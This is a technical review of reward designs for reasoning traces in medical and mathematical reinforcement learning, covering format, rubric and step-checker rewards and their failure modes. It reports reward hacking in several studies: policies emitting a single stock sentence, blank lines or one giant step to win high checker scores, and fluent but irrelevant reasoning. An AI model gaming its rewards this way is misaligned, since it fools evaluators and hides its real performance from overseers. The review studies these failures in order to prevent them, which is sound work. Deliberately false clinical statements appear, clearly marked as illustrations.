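In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer doctors' questions about hospital patients. Their reward gives up to 1 point for medical content, scored against written criteria, and up to 2 points for layout, checked by a program. The program gives one layout point if the output consists of reasoning between two tags followed by an answer. For the Qwen3 model, it splits the other layout point into 0.4 for exactly one opening tag, 0.4 for exactly one closing tag and 0.2 for an answer after them.

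Two thirds of the maximum reward is therefore for layout rather than medical content. GRPO limits the harm by subtracting the group's mean reward. Once every rollout has the right layout, they all get the same 2 points, and any differences in their rewards come from the medical criteria.

For their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, Nagar and colleagues also rewarded reasoning that looked organized. A program counts markers such as "Step 1:", bullet points and transition words, and the reward is the count divided by three, capped at 1. An invented trace such as "Step 1: The clot is acute. Step 2: Warfarin works within minutes. Step 3: Give warfarin." could get the full reward, even though the second step is false and the third is dangerous. The correct statement "The clot is acute and heparin works quickly" would get 0 because it contains no markers.

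The researchers found that this reward helped the smallest model but not the 8-billion-parameter one. A very small model may not write any steps without the reward, while a larger one probably writes three anyway. No person or judge model checks the reasoning for this part of the reward.

### Penalties for skipping the reasoning

A model can also produce the right tags with almost nothing between them. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) gives an example from a medical exam question about a man with itchy, watery eyes. The model's entire reasoning is one sentence stating that ketotifen eye drops are the most appropriate treatment. In a second kind of reward hacking, the model writes its reasoning before the opening tag. This is a much smaller fault, since a doctor could still read the reasoning.

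Tarek and Beheshti subtract a penalty for each:

reward = correctness − 0.5 × answer penalty − 0.3 × layout penalty

The correctness score is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for a wrong one in a bad format. The formula gives no value for a right answer in a bad format, although this is one of the cases the reward is meant to prevent. For the answer penalty, an encoder compares the reasoning with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the highest cosine similarity becomes the penalty if it exceeds a threshold. The layout penalty is a fixed amount that applies when the model writes too many words before the opening tag.

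If the ketotifen sentence had a similarity of 0.8, it would still earn 0.6, while a careful trace that ended in a wrong answer would earn 0. A false reason would probably receive no penalty. For example, "Ketotifen kills the bacteria that make eyes itch" is false, because ketotifen is an antihistamine and does not treat bacterial infections, but the sentence does not resemble the stock phrases.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two small models on 1,000 MedQA questions and tested them on 200 other MedQA questions and 200 health questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A violation is an output that triggers either penalty.

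| Model and test | Measure | Untrained | Trained without penalties | Trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MedQA | Accuracy | 10% | 34% | 40% |
| | Violations | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro | Accuracy | 12% | 19% | 19% |
| | Violations | 57% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MedQA | Accuracy | 41% | 41% | 42% |
| | Violations | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU-Pro | Accuracy | 18% | 20% | 15% |
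| | Violations | 30% | 32% | 36% |

The penalties reduced violations for Qwen on both tests. For Llama they helped only on MedQA, and on MMLU-Pro the model trained with them had the lowest accuracy and the most violations. Untrained Qwen scored 10% on four-option questions, where random guessing would get 25%, so many of its answers were probably in a form the scoring program could not read. Some of its improvement after training may come from learning the required format.

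Nobody with medical training checked the reasoning. Fifteen volunteers without clinical expertise compared the trained Llama model with the untrained one, mainly on format. They preferred the trained model in 74 of 150 comparisons and the untrained one in 25. Two judge models also scored the traces, but their scores for reasoning quality were almost uncorrelated (0.055). One of them, MedGemma-4B, rated a response as compliant overall even though the response put its answer before its reasoning and diagnosed salicylate poisoning (salicylates include aspirin) in a patient whose salicylate level was normal.

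### Rewarding the parts of an argument

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, reward a trace for being built like an argument. They draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in whose model a claim rests on evidence and a "warrant" explains why the evidence supports the claim. A small classifier labels each sentence with one or more of eight roles. Besides claims, evidence and warrants, these include qualifiers such as "probably" and monitoring, in which the model checks its own progress. The score is

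TRACE = 0.7 × validity + 0.3 × coherence

Validity measures how well each sentence's labels match an approved combination, averaged over the trace. A plain claim gets 1, and a claim with a qualifier gets 0.5. Coherence depends on the order of the sentences:

coherence = ½ × (1 + (good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions)

Moving from a warrant to a claim is a good transition, and following one self-check with another is a bad one.

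TRACE gives a perfect 1 to the invented trace "Warfarin works within minutes. The patient should therefore receive warfarin" if the classifier labels the sentences as a warrant and a claim, even though the warrant is false. Kim and Yang acknowledge that TRACE does not measure factual correctness. A correct trace that ends "The patient should probably receive heparin" can get at most 0.825 because of the word "probably". This penalty for caution would also be a problem in medicine, where doctors often have good reason to be unsure.

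A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and also tested on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. A right answer earned 2 points, while TRACE and a reward for length could each add at most 1 point.

| Reward | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 74.75% | 55.80% |
| Correctness and length | 77.86% | 57.93% |
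| Correctness, length and TRACE | 84.69% | 59.90% |

Adding TRACE produced about 90 more correct answers on GSM8K and 23 more on ARC-Challenge. The ARC-Challenge gain could be chance, but the GSM8K gain is large, and only the TRACE term differs between the two training runs. It remains unclear whether the model learned to argue better or just to avoid circular self-doubt, which TRACE also penalizes.

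In preliminary runs without the correctness reward, the policy hacked TRACE. With TRACE alone, it cut its reasoning to a single claim with minimal evidence. When the length reward was added, it wrote well-structured but factually irrelevant reasoning. Rewarding structure was therefore useful only when the answer was also checked.

Kim and Yang also report a correlation of 0.74 between TRACE and accuracy across seven models and 39 benchmarks. This probably overstates how well TRACE would predict accuracy elsewhere, because they chose the good and bad transitions by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the highest correlation. Three language researchers checked the classifier's labels on 400 sentences, and the average F1 was 0.67. Kim and Yang report no human check of whether the trained model's reasoning was true.

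### Criteria drawn from the patient's later care

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points, that a judge model marks as met or not met. Unlike TRACE, a rubric can refer to the facts of a case. Nagar and colleagues generated a rubric for each question. They split each record of a real hospital stay at a random moment. Qwen3-32B read both parts and wrote a question that a doctor could answer from the first part, a reference answer supported by later events, and a rubric. The policy received only the first part and the question.

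Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and negative ones describe harmful or distracting content:

reward = points of all criteria met / sum of the positive points

Negative results count as 0. For the clot example, a rubric might give 8 points for recommending a fast-acting drug such as heparin, and 4 each for noting that the clot is recent, considering the risk of bleeding, and writing clearly. It might subtract 8 for recommending warfarin alone. The sentence recommending heparin for a recent thrombosis would earn 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 of 20 points, or 0.8. The sentence recommending warfarin for an acute clot would earn 4 + 4 − 8 = 0.

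This is the right order, but it depends on the rubric's negative criterion, without which the warfarin sentence would get 0.4. The floor at 0 also means that a useless response and a dangerous one can get the same reward, in which case GRPO doesn't reinforce the useless one over the dangerous one.

The judge, also Qwen3-32B, has the reference answer and its reasoning when grading, but it scores the response against the criteria instead of matching the policy's steps to an expert's, as in MRPO. It grades the reasoning and answer together, so a strong answer can compensate for a weak explanation.

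On new patients, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's share of the rubric points from 75.3% to 78.0%. Nagar and colleagues then merged the trained model with the original, keeping only about 15% of the changes that training had made to its weights. This raised the score to 85.0%, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5, so most of the lead over GPT-5 came from merging. MedGemma-4B gained much more from GRPO, going from 27.0% to 63.4%. The same process produced the training and test rubrics, and the same judge applied both, which favors models trained this way.

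The final 8-billion-parameter model wrote about 8,300 characters per response, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5. Rubrics encourage long responses because each additional correct point can meet another criterion. Doctors disagreed about whether the extra length was useful. In blind comparisons, two orthopedic surgeons preferred the model to GPT-5 85.6% of the time, and two family doctors preferred it 48.0% of the time. In some comments, the surgeons praised the model for being comprehensive, but the family doctors objected to exhaustive tests when resources are limited.

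These four doctors also checked the rubrics and the judge. They accepted 89% of the criteria as relevant and agreed with 76.7% of the judge's marks on the trained model's responses. Cohen's kappa was 0.42, which Nagar and colleagues call substantial, although it is moderate on the scale they cite. The doctors also found mixed-up patient information in 16 cases. Sometimes the model recommended a new drug without mentioning what the patient was already taking, which could hide a dangerous interaction. The researchers suggest adding a standard criterion for this. A public hospital already uses the model to draft notes, which its doctors can edit before saving.

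### Turning the points into a reward

Two rubrics with the same criteria can train a model differently if they weigh harm differently. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, compared several ways of combining the marks. Their judge, GPT-OSS-120B, checked each criterion separately. Let p be the share of the positive points that a response earns, n the share of the negative points it incurs, and c the number of criteria. Their two new rewards are

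hybrid = 15p − 4.5n, plus 5 for a perfect response

complexity-aware = 20 × (p − 0.5n)^1.2 × (1 + 0.2 × log(1 + c) / log 26)

In both formulas, a negative result from the subtraction counts as 0.

Suppose one response meets every positive criterion but also does everything the rubric warns against, while another earns 60% of the positive points and does nothing harmful. The hybrid reward is higher for the harmful response, at 10.5 versus 9. The complexity-aware reward is higher for the safe one, because p − 0.5n is 0.6 for the safe response and 0.5 for the harmful one.

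Ahmadi and colleagues designed the last factor of the complexity-aware reward to make the model learn more from questions with long rubrics, but it cannot have that effect in GRPO as they describe it. All rollouts for a question are scored on the same number of criteria, so the factor multiplies every reward in the group by the same amount, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it.

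The new rewards still did better than two earlier ones on 500 heart-related questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by doctors. Accuracy was 49.8% with the hybrid reward and 50.2% with the complexity-aware one. With the earlier rewards, it was 39.6% for a weighted sum of the marks and 41.2% for a single overall score from the judge. Qwen3-14B scored 36.2% before this training, but the trained models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, and the paper gives no score for that step alone.

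The test may not have penalized harmful content. Every F1 score in the results is exactly the value you would calculate from the accuracy if all the correct labels were positive. In that case, a model could lose points for leaving out something good but not for including something bad. No doctor reviewed the outputs.

### Why OralGPT-Omni ignores the reasoning behind wrong answers

For a model that interprets dental images, Hao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *OralGPT-Omni*, used GPT-5-nano to score the answer and the reasoning separately, each from 0 to 1. The judge considers whether the reasoning is factually sound, logically coherent and consistent with the answer. The total reward is

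R = α × answer + β × trace + γ × format

The three weights add up to 1. If the answer score is 0, the trace term drops out.

This gate matters because rewarding consistency alone can favor a confident mistake. A trace that wrongly labels a shadow on an X-ray as decay and ends with a diagnosis of decay is consistent with its answer. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the judge gives this trace 0.9 because it reads well. Without the gate, the reward would be 0.36 + 0.10 = 0.46, while a rollout with a partly right answer scored at 0.3 and a clumsy trace scored at 0.2 would get 0.33. With the gate, the reward for the wrong diagnosis falls to 0.10.

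The gate opens as soon as the answer earns any credit. If the judge gave 0.1 to the wrong diagnosis for mentioning the right tooth, its total would jump to 0.51. A higher threshold would prevent this but would also remove the trace reward from more answers that are partly right.

Like gated word overlap in mathematics, the trace reward cannot rank attempts when they all fail. Hao and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing questions of medium difficulty. From 5,000 questions, they kept 2,000 on which an earlier model's average score over five attempts was between 0.2 and 0.8 and its best and worst scores differed by at least 0.4.

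Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the paper's dental benchmark from 48.67 to 51.84 out of 100. The main experiments include no run that omits either the trace reward or the gate, so the contribution of each is unknown. Two dentists checked 300 of the traces that GPT-5-mini wrote for supervised fine-tuning, and a radiologist assessed responses from the finished model. During reinforcement learning, only the judge model checked the reasoning.

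### Reasoning that cites its evidence

A judge that relies on its own medical knowledge may accept a false statement that sounds plausible. In *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the model can search for medical documents before it answers, and the judge compares the model's reasoning with them. Each document has an identifier, which the model should cite when it uses the document.

With help from clinicians, the researchers wrote criteria for five parts of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient, and assessing the final decision. They tested an initial 26 criteria on 300 traces. A program flagged criteria that overlapped, rarely applied, or on which nearly every trace scored the same, and a language model merged or rewrote some of them. A medical expert then edited the remaining 15.

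The procedure drops any criterion that more than 95% of traces meet. This makes the rewards more varied, which helps GRPO, but it could remove important safety checks. For example, if 4% of traces ignored a patient's allergy, the procedure would drop a criterion about allergies, even though those traces might be the most dangerous.

The reward for each step works as follows:

1. The type of step determines which criteria apply. The first step must ask a clear question, and a search must look for relevant evidence. Once the model has documents, its next step must appraise and apply them. A step that gives the final answer must also assess the decision.
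2. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite reads the step and the documents from the previous search, then marks each criterion as met or not met.
3. The program combines the marks into one score and compares it with the scores of other steps taken in a similar situation with similar evidence. Normalizing the score within this group, as GRPO does with rewards, gives the step's process advantage.
4. The program adds 0.05 times this process advantage to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the final answer.

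In the clot example, the model might find a document saying that warfarin takes days to work, then cite it as a reason to give warfarin alone. The citation would look credible, but the judge could compare it with the document and mark the evidence as misapplied.

The weight is applied after normalization, so unlike a weight on word overlap in GRPO, it does not cancel out when all answers are wrong. If two of eight answers are right, a wrong rollout has an outcome advantage of −0.58, and a step in it with a process advantage of +1 has a total advantage of −0.53. If all eight answers are wrong, the same step gets +0.05.

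The table shows average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks, three of which supplied no training questions. One column shows results with a single process score added for the whole rollout, and the last shows results with separate scores added for the steps.

| Model | Outcome reward | With one process score | With step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.0% | 41.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.5% | 56.8% | 61.2% |
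| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned first | 46.0% | 43.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned first | 57.4% | 57.1% | 59.5% |

Adding step scores to the outcome reward raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 points for the models without prior fine-tuning. The paper's introduction puts the gain at 10.8 points, which its results do not support. After fine-tuning on traces by DeepSeek-R1, the gains shrank to 1.1 and 2.1 points, so part of what the models learned from step scores may be habits they could also learn from examples. For Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning, more than half of the gain came from a benchmark of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. On the MMLU-Pro health questions, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.5%.

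Scoring the whole rollout either barely improved the results or made them worse. This is the clearest evidence in these medical studies that the position of the reward within a trace matters.

The reasoning also improved by the researchers' own criteria. For Qwen3-4B, the score for applying evidence rose from 23.3 to 41.4 out of 100, and the score for assessing the decision rose from 9.0 to 19.1. But training rewarded these same criteria, and the comparison leaves out the model trained on outcomes alone, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the step scores. Clinicians annotated some example traces, but the judge model did the scoring during training.

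"Faithful" here means the documents support the reasoning. The documents could be wrong or out of date, and a well-supported trace may not show how the model reached its answer.

*Clinical-R1* (2025) rewards comprehensiveness along with accuracy and faithfulness. Nagar and colleagues group it with methods that use rules and fixed references to compute rewards, and their comparison of earlier work lists no clinician validation for it. Rewarding comprehensiveness is useful because a faithful trace can still omit something vital. For example, a trace may contain no unsupported statement and cite a heparin guideline correctly, but never mention the patient's recent brain hemorrhage. The reward would discourage that omission, but it could also encourage the exhaustive lists that the family doctors disliked in *CLR-voyance*.

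## Models trained to check each step

A process reward model learns to judge steps from many labeled examples, so it doesn't need a reference trace for each question, as BLEU, sentence embeddings and MRPO's judge do. A correct step can therefore score well even if it differs from an expert's in wording or method. A small trained checker also takes less compute to run than a large prompted judge. But the quality of its labels limits the accuracy of its scores, and training a policy on those scores can lead it to produce steps that the checker wrongly accepts.

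### Labels from people and from continuations

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared labels for reasoning steps with labels for final answers on grade-school math problems. Both led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but feedback on steps made the reasoning sounder. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with faulty reasoning fell to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%.

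At OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected human labels on a much larger scale for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels for individual steps in solutions to competition problems. They used a checker trained on these labels to pick the best of many finished solutions, not to train a policy. It picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a checker trained on final answers.

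*Math-Shepherd* (2024) replaced the human labelers with sampling. From each step, a language model writes several continuations, and the step's label is the share that reach the known answer. If six of eight reach it, the label is 0.75. Reinforcement learning with a checker trained on these labels raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%.

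Such a label measures whether a step can still lead to the right answer, and wrong steps often can. Suppose a trace for 15 × 12 contains the wrong step "15 × 10 + 15 × 2 = 150 + 20". If six of eight continuations correct the error and end at 180, the step gets a label of 0.75. The correct step "15 × 12 = 30 × 6" gets only 0.5 if the model then miscalculates 30 × 6 in half of the continuations.

Guessing makes step labels based on final answers less reliable for multiple-choice medical questions. After a false statement about warfarin, a model that picks at random among four options will still be right a quarter of the time. *Math-Shepherd* also describes a cruder label, which counts a step as good if any continuation reaches the correct answer. With eight random guesses, the false statement would be labeled good about 90% of the time.

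*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared many checkers on ProcessBench, a test in which a checker must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognize that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. A 7-billion-parameter checker trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 28.9, and one built on the same base model with PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5. On the hardest of the four problem sets, they scored 7.7 and 44.3. The two checkers learned from different solutions as well as different labels, so the labels may not explain all of this very wide gap.

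### Why the sum of the scores is a bad reward

When each step in a trace has its own score, the way the scores are combined can matter as much as the scores themselves. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with the sum of the rewards that follow it. Ten mediocre steps scored 0.6 each then total 6.0, while four good steps scored 0.9 each total only 3.6, so a policy can raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps. If the reward is instead the lowest step score, the same traces get 0.6 and 0.9, and the shorter, better one gets the higher reward.

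PURE, the method introduced in *Stop Summation* (2025), values each step at the lowest score among that step and the later ones. If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the first is worth 0.2 because it led to a bad step, whereas summing the scores would make it worth 1.9. *Stop Summation* identifies summing as the main cause of reward hacking with step checkers, because it trains the policy to favor whatever kind of step scores highly.

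Cheng, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on step scores alone and report an average accuracy of 49.3% on five mathematics tests. They report 48.3% for training on checked answers alone and 53.3% for combining the two. Using the minimum step score did not prevent reward hacking, since the 49.3% figure comes from a version of the model saved before hacking began. Checking the answers to a tenth of the questions prevented hacking for 500 training steps.

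The case for the minimum is less clear in the training records, published as *Logs of PURE*. The 53.3% came from a run with 8,000 questions, 800 of which had checked answers. When all 8,000 had checked answers, the minimum reached 50.9% and the sum, which also trained stably, reached 51.2%. The minimum seems to help mainly when checked answers are scarce. The drop from 53.3% to 50.9% may be noise, since most of it comes from one test where ten percentage points equal about four questions.

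A policy can also exploit the minimum step score by writing fewer steps, because each additional step is another chance of a low score. In one variant of PURE, the policy learned to write each solution as a single, extremely long step.

### Step rewards derived from answers

PRIME, described in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), needs no step labels. Its checker is itself a language model, trained only on whether answers are right. The reward for each token is

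reward = β × log(probability under the checker / probability under a fixed reference model)

where β is a constant. Training pushes the sum of these rewards up for traces with right answers and down for those with wrong ones. A token that the checker finds twice as probable as the reference model does gets +0.69β, and one that it finds half as probable gets −0.69β. During the policy's training, PRIME keeps updating the checker on the policy's newest rollouts. This makes a loophole harder to exploit for long, and it is cheap because the only labels are checked answers. PRIME reached the same training reward as an outcome reward in about 40% of the steps.

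However, only the sum has to be right, so the checker may mark the wrong step as the mistake. Fan and colleagues trained a checker by a closely related method on 197,000 solutions, and it scored 41.5 on ProcessBench. Evidently, a training signal can be useful even if it doesn't accurately locate the errors in a solution.

### DeepSeek's reasons for leaving step checkers out

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three reasons:

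- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be unsatisfactory, and people cannot label enough steps.
- A learned checker inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing resources and complicates the whole process.

Medicine provides an example of the first reason. "The clot is acute, so give heparin and watch for bleeding" could count as one step or three, and the sum and the minimum of the step scores both depend on how it is divided.

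DeepSeek found that checkers were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search. In these uses, the scores do not change the policy, so the policy cannot learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. DeepSeek also wrote that its failed attempts do not mean the approach cannot work.

### Fluent steps and false logic

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether two popular 7-billion-parameter checkers respond to logic or to style. They had GPT-4o edit mathematical solutions or their accompanying questions, then measured how much the checkers' scores changed on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average changes.

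| Edit | Qwen checker | Skywork checker |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question replaced with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers changed in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |

Rephrasing barely changed the scores, which is an advantage over word overlap. But neither checker reliably gave a lower score when the solution no longer answered the question. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork usually detects a replaced question and Qwen usually doesn't, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. Skywork's scores also changed little when false assumptions were added, but this failure is slightly less serious than it looks. In the paper's example, the added assumption is that two numbers are greater than 20, and a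 solution that never uses it may still be sound.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and Wang, 2025) reports the same weakness in several reward models. Removing the problem statement had little effect on the scores, but changing numbers or disrupting the flow of the reasoning affected them greatly. In medicine, a checker like this might give a high score to coherent reasoning about a different patient.

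Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems with step scores as the only reward. With a smaller Skywork checker, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, they rephrased its solutions to new problems. Rephrasing lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472, while the untrained policy scored 0.246. They conclude that 43% of the gain, (0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246), came from style.

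This estimate is rough because it assumes that rephrasing removed only style. The other 57% was not necessarily better reasoning, since almost all the answers were still wrong. Still, the result shows why testing a checker on fixed texts can be misleading, since a checker that ignores ordinary rewording may respond strongly to the phrases that a policy finds after thousands of attempts.

With the Qwen checker, the researchers used the lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the policy was answering every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so it received a perfect score, even though accuracy fell to zero.

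These runs show that step scores can rise to the maximum without the model getting any better at mathematics. However, such a small model solves almost no AIME problems to begin with, so the same failure may not occur with a stronger policy.

### VeriGate: step scores only when every answer is wrong

One response to reward hacking is to use the checker only when the outcome reward provides no signal. *VeriGate* (2026) uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and step scores when all the answers are wrong. If all are right, the model learns nothing from the question. This is the opposite of the gates on word overlap and on OralGPT-Omni's judge, which reward the trace only when the answer earns credit.

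The gate opens often, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH training set before it was trained. The researchers trained this model with several versions of the reward, using the same Qwen checker that Tiwari and colleagues tested. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only, GRPO | 24.8% |
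| Answers only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of the step scores, no gate | 10.0% |
| Product of the step scores, with the gate | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step, no gate | 21.7% |
| Separate credit for each step, with the gate (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

VeriGate scored 3.0 points higher than GRPO on the smaller model and 1.6 points higher on a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of the relative gains on each test, which give great weight to tests with low scores. The AMC test alone accounted for more than two thirds of the smaller model's gain. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, scored within 1.2 points of VeriGate without using a checker.

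A faulty checker does less damage when a gate stops it from overruling a checked answer. Adding this gate to the product of the scores raised accuracy by 16.7 points, and giving each step separate credit added another 1.1.

Inside the gate, VeriGate still credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, then normalizes these totals across the group. Suppose a group has two failed rollouts, one with ten steps at 0.6 and one with four at 0.9. Their first steps have totals of 6.0 and 3.6. The 14 totals have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.62, so the first step of the longer, weaker rollout gets an advantage of +1.85, while the first step of the better one gets +0.37. *DeepSeekMath* avoids this by normalizing the scores before adding them up. A step at 0.6 is then below average, and more such steps lower the total.

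Length was already a problem with this checker. When the researchers rewarded the product of the step scores without a gate, high-scoring wrong solutions tended to be longer than low-scoring ones, with more steps and more stock words.

They also scored the trained models' solutions to hard problems with Math-Shepherd's checker, which they had not used in training. The model trained on the ungated product got 0.51 from the Qwen checker but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's. VeriGate's model got 0.20 and 0.14, so its improvement carried over better to the second checker. Each model solved less than 2% of these problems, though, and agreement between two checkers doesn't prove that the reasoning was right.

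### A checker trained without labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of where to get the labels. Its checker, uPRM, learns from the probabilities that an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step.

Suppose the model gives "correct" a probability of 0.9 after the first step and 0.3 after the second. The first mistake is then in the first step with probability 0.1 and in the second with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the second step is the most plausible place for it. The remaining 0.27 covers a later mistake or none. The researchers score several solutions together, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones, and train uPRM to choose the first-mistake positions that make the whole set most plausible. They take the solutions from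 PRM800K but don't use its human labels.

On ProcessBench, uPRM averaged 48.4, compared with 37.2 for the same language model judging each solution separately. Fan and colleagues report a higher score, 56.5, for a checker trained on PRM800K's human labels. But when Gadetsky and colleagues trained three policies using PURE's minimum, uPRM did better as a reward than an otherwise identical checker trained on the human labels. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

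| Policy | Checked answers | Human-labeled checker | uPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | Collapsed | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | Collapsed | 48.6% |

The 45.8% and uPRM's 48.6% each come from the last version saved before reward hacking began. On the two Math models, uPRM showed no sign of hacking throughout training in any of three runs. This is evidence against DeepSeek's claim that hacking is inevitable, although the runs lasted only 532 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero.

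The two checkers failed in different ways. With the human-labeled checker, the policy learned to write almost nothing, sometimes just blank lines, which earned a reward of about 0.65. With uPRM, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct opening step and stop. When asked for the values of n where |2n − 7| = 3, it explained that there are two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, but solved neither. uPRM gave this response 0.99 because it rewards correct steps whether or not the problem is solved.

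To find the cause, the researchers trained another checker with ordinary supervised learning on labels produced by uPRM. With this checker, the policy put the whole solution into a single step instead of writing empty answers. How a checker fails therefore seems to depend more on its labels than on its training method.

Adding checked answers for a tenth of the questions did not reliably help, although Cheng and colleagues had found that the same share was enough to keep training stable. With the checker trained on human labels, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy began hacking the reward earlier with these answers than without them.

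### TIPS: learning to check steps by judging answers

In TIPS, a method from Fan and colleagues, a language model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its reasoning, then labels each step of the solution and predicts whether the answer is right. The model gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The step labels aren't rewarded directly, but GRPO reinforces the whole output, so careful checking should become more common if it leads to more accurate predictions.

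Fan and colleagues used 3,200 solutions with known outcomes. These are ProcessBench scores from their comparison:

| Checker | Source of training labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | None | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 checked answers | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | None | 87.9 |

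A model with 4 billion parameters thus overtook a trained checker 18 times its size. When a related model had to give its labels without writing out its thinking, training improved its score by only 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

Fan and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In simplified form, it is

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty left by wrong verdicts − uncertainty left once the steps are known

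The left side measures, in bits, how much information the checker's thinking contains about which steps are correct. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally likely (1 bit), the checker's verdict is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the answer is right exactly when every step is (0 bits). The thinking must then contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. That information could be little more than whether there is a mistake somewhere. Locating the mistake among ten steps can take more than 3 bits, so the bound alone does not explain the high ProcessBench score.

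Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned this shortcut. It quickly became better at predicting whether answers were right, but its ability to find the first mistake peaked early and then declined. Multiple-choice medical questions could encourage the same behavior, because a lucky guess can give a flawed trace the right answer. The last term of the bound is then large, and a checker can learn to predict whether answers are right without learning much about the steps.

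Better checking also did little to improve the choice between finished solutions. When the checker picked one of eight solutions to each problem, TIPS raised accuracy from 72.8% to 73.3%, although its ProcessBench score had risen by 25 points. Gadetsky and colleagues saw a similar result in their version of this test, where ten checkers all scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. The main experiments with TIPS did not use it to reward a policy, so its resistance to reward hacking is unknown.

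### Checking medical steps against guidelines

Checking a claim such as "warfarin works within minutes" requires medical knowledge, whereas a mathematical step contains most of what a checker needs. *Med-PRM* (2025) therefore retrieves passages from clinical guidelines and medical literature, which its checker reads along with the question and the reasoning. Its step labels come from a large language model given the same kind of evidence, rather than from continuations, so a false statement about warfarin can get a low label even if most continuations choose the right drug.

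*Med-PRM* reports accuracy gains of up to 13.5% over the base models. When the checker selected among answers by Meerkat, a medical model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on MedQA exceeded 80%. This mainly shows that the checker is useful for choosing an answer, not that a policy could train on its scores for long without exploiting them.

Using Med-PRM as MRPO's judge lowered accuracy in Jung and colleagues' run, but this was hardly a fair test because Med-PRM cannot see the images. Text-only cases have a similar gap. A guideline can confirm that heparin suits a fresh clot, but not that this patient's clot is fresh, which has to be checked against the patient's record. The checker also has to find the right passage, and if its search misses the one on a rare drug interaction, a true statement about that interaction may look unsupported.

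### Intermediate answers that a program can check

Some steps do not need a learned checker. *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to alternate between thinking and short answers to parts of the question. If asked where a film's director was born, the model first names the director and then the birthplace. A program compares each answer with a known one, so fluent wording does not increase the reward.

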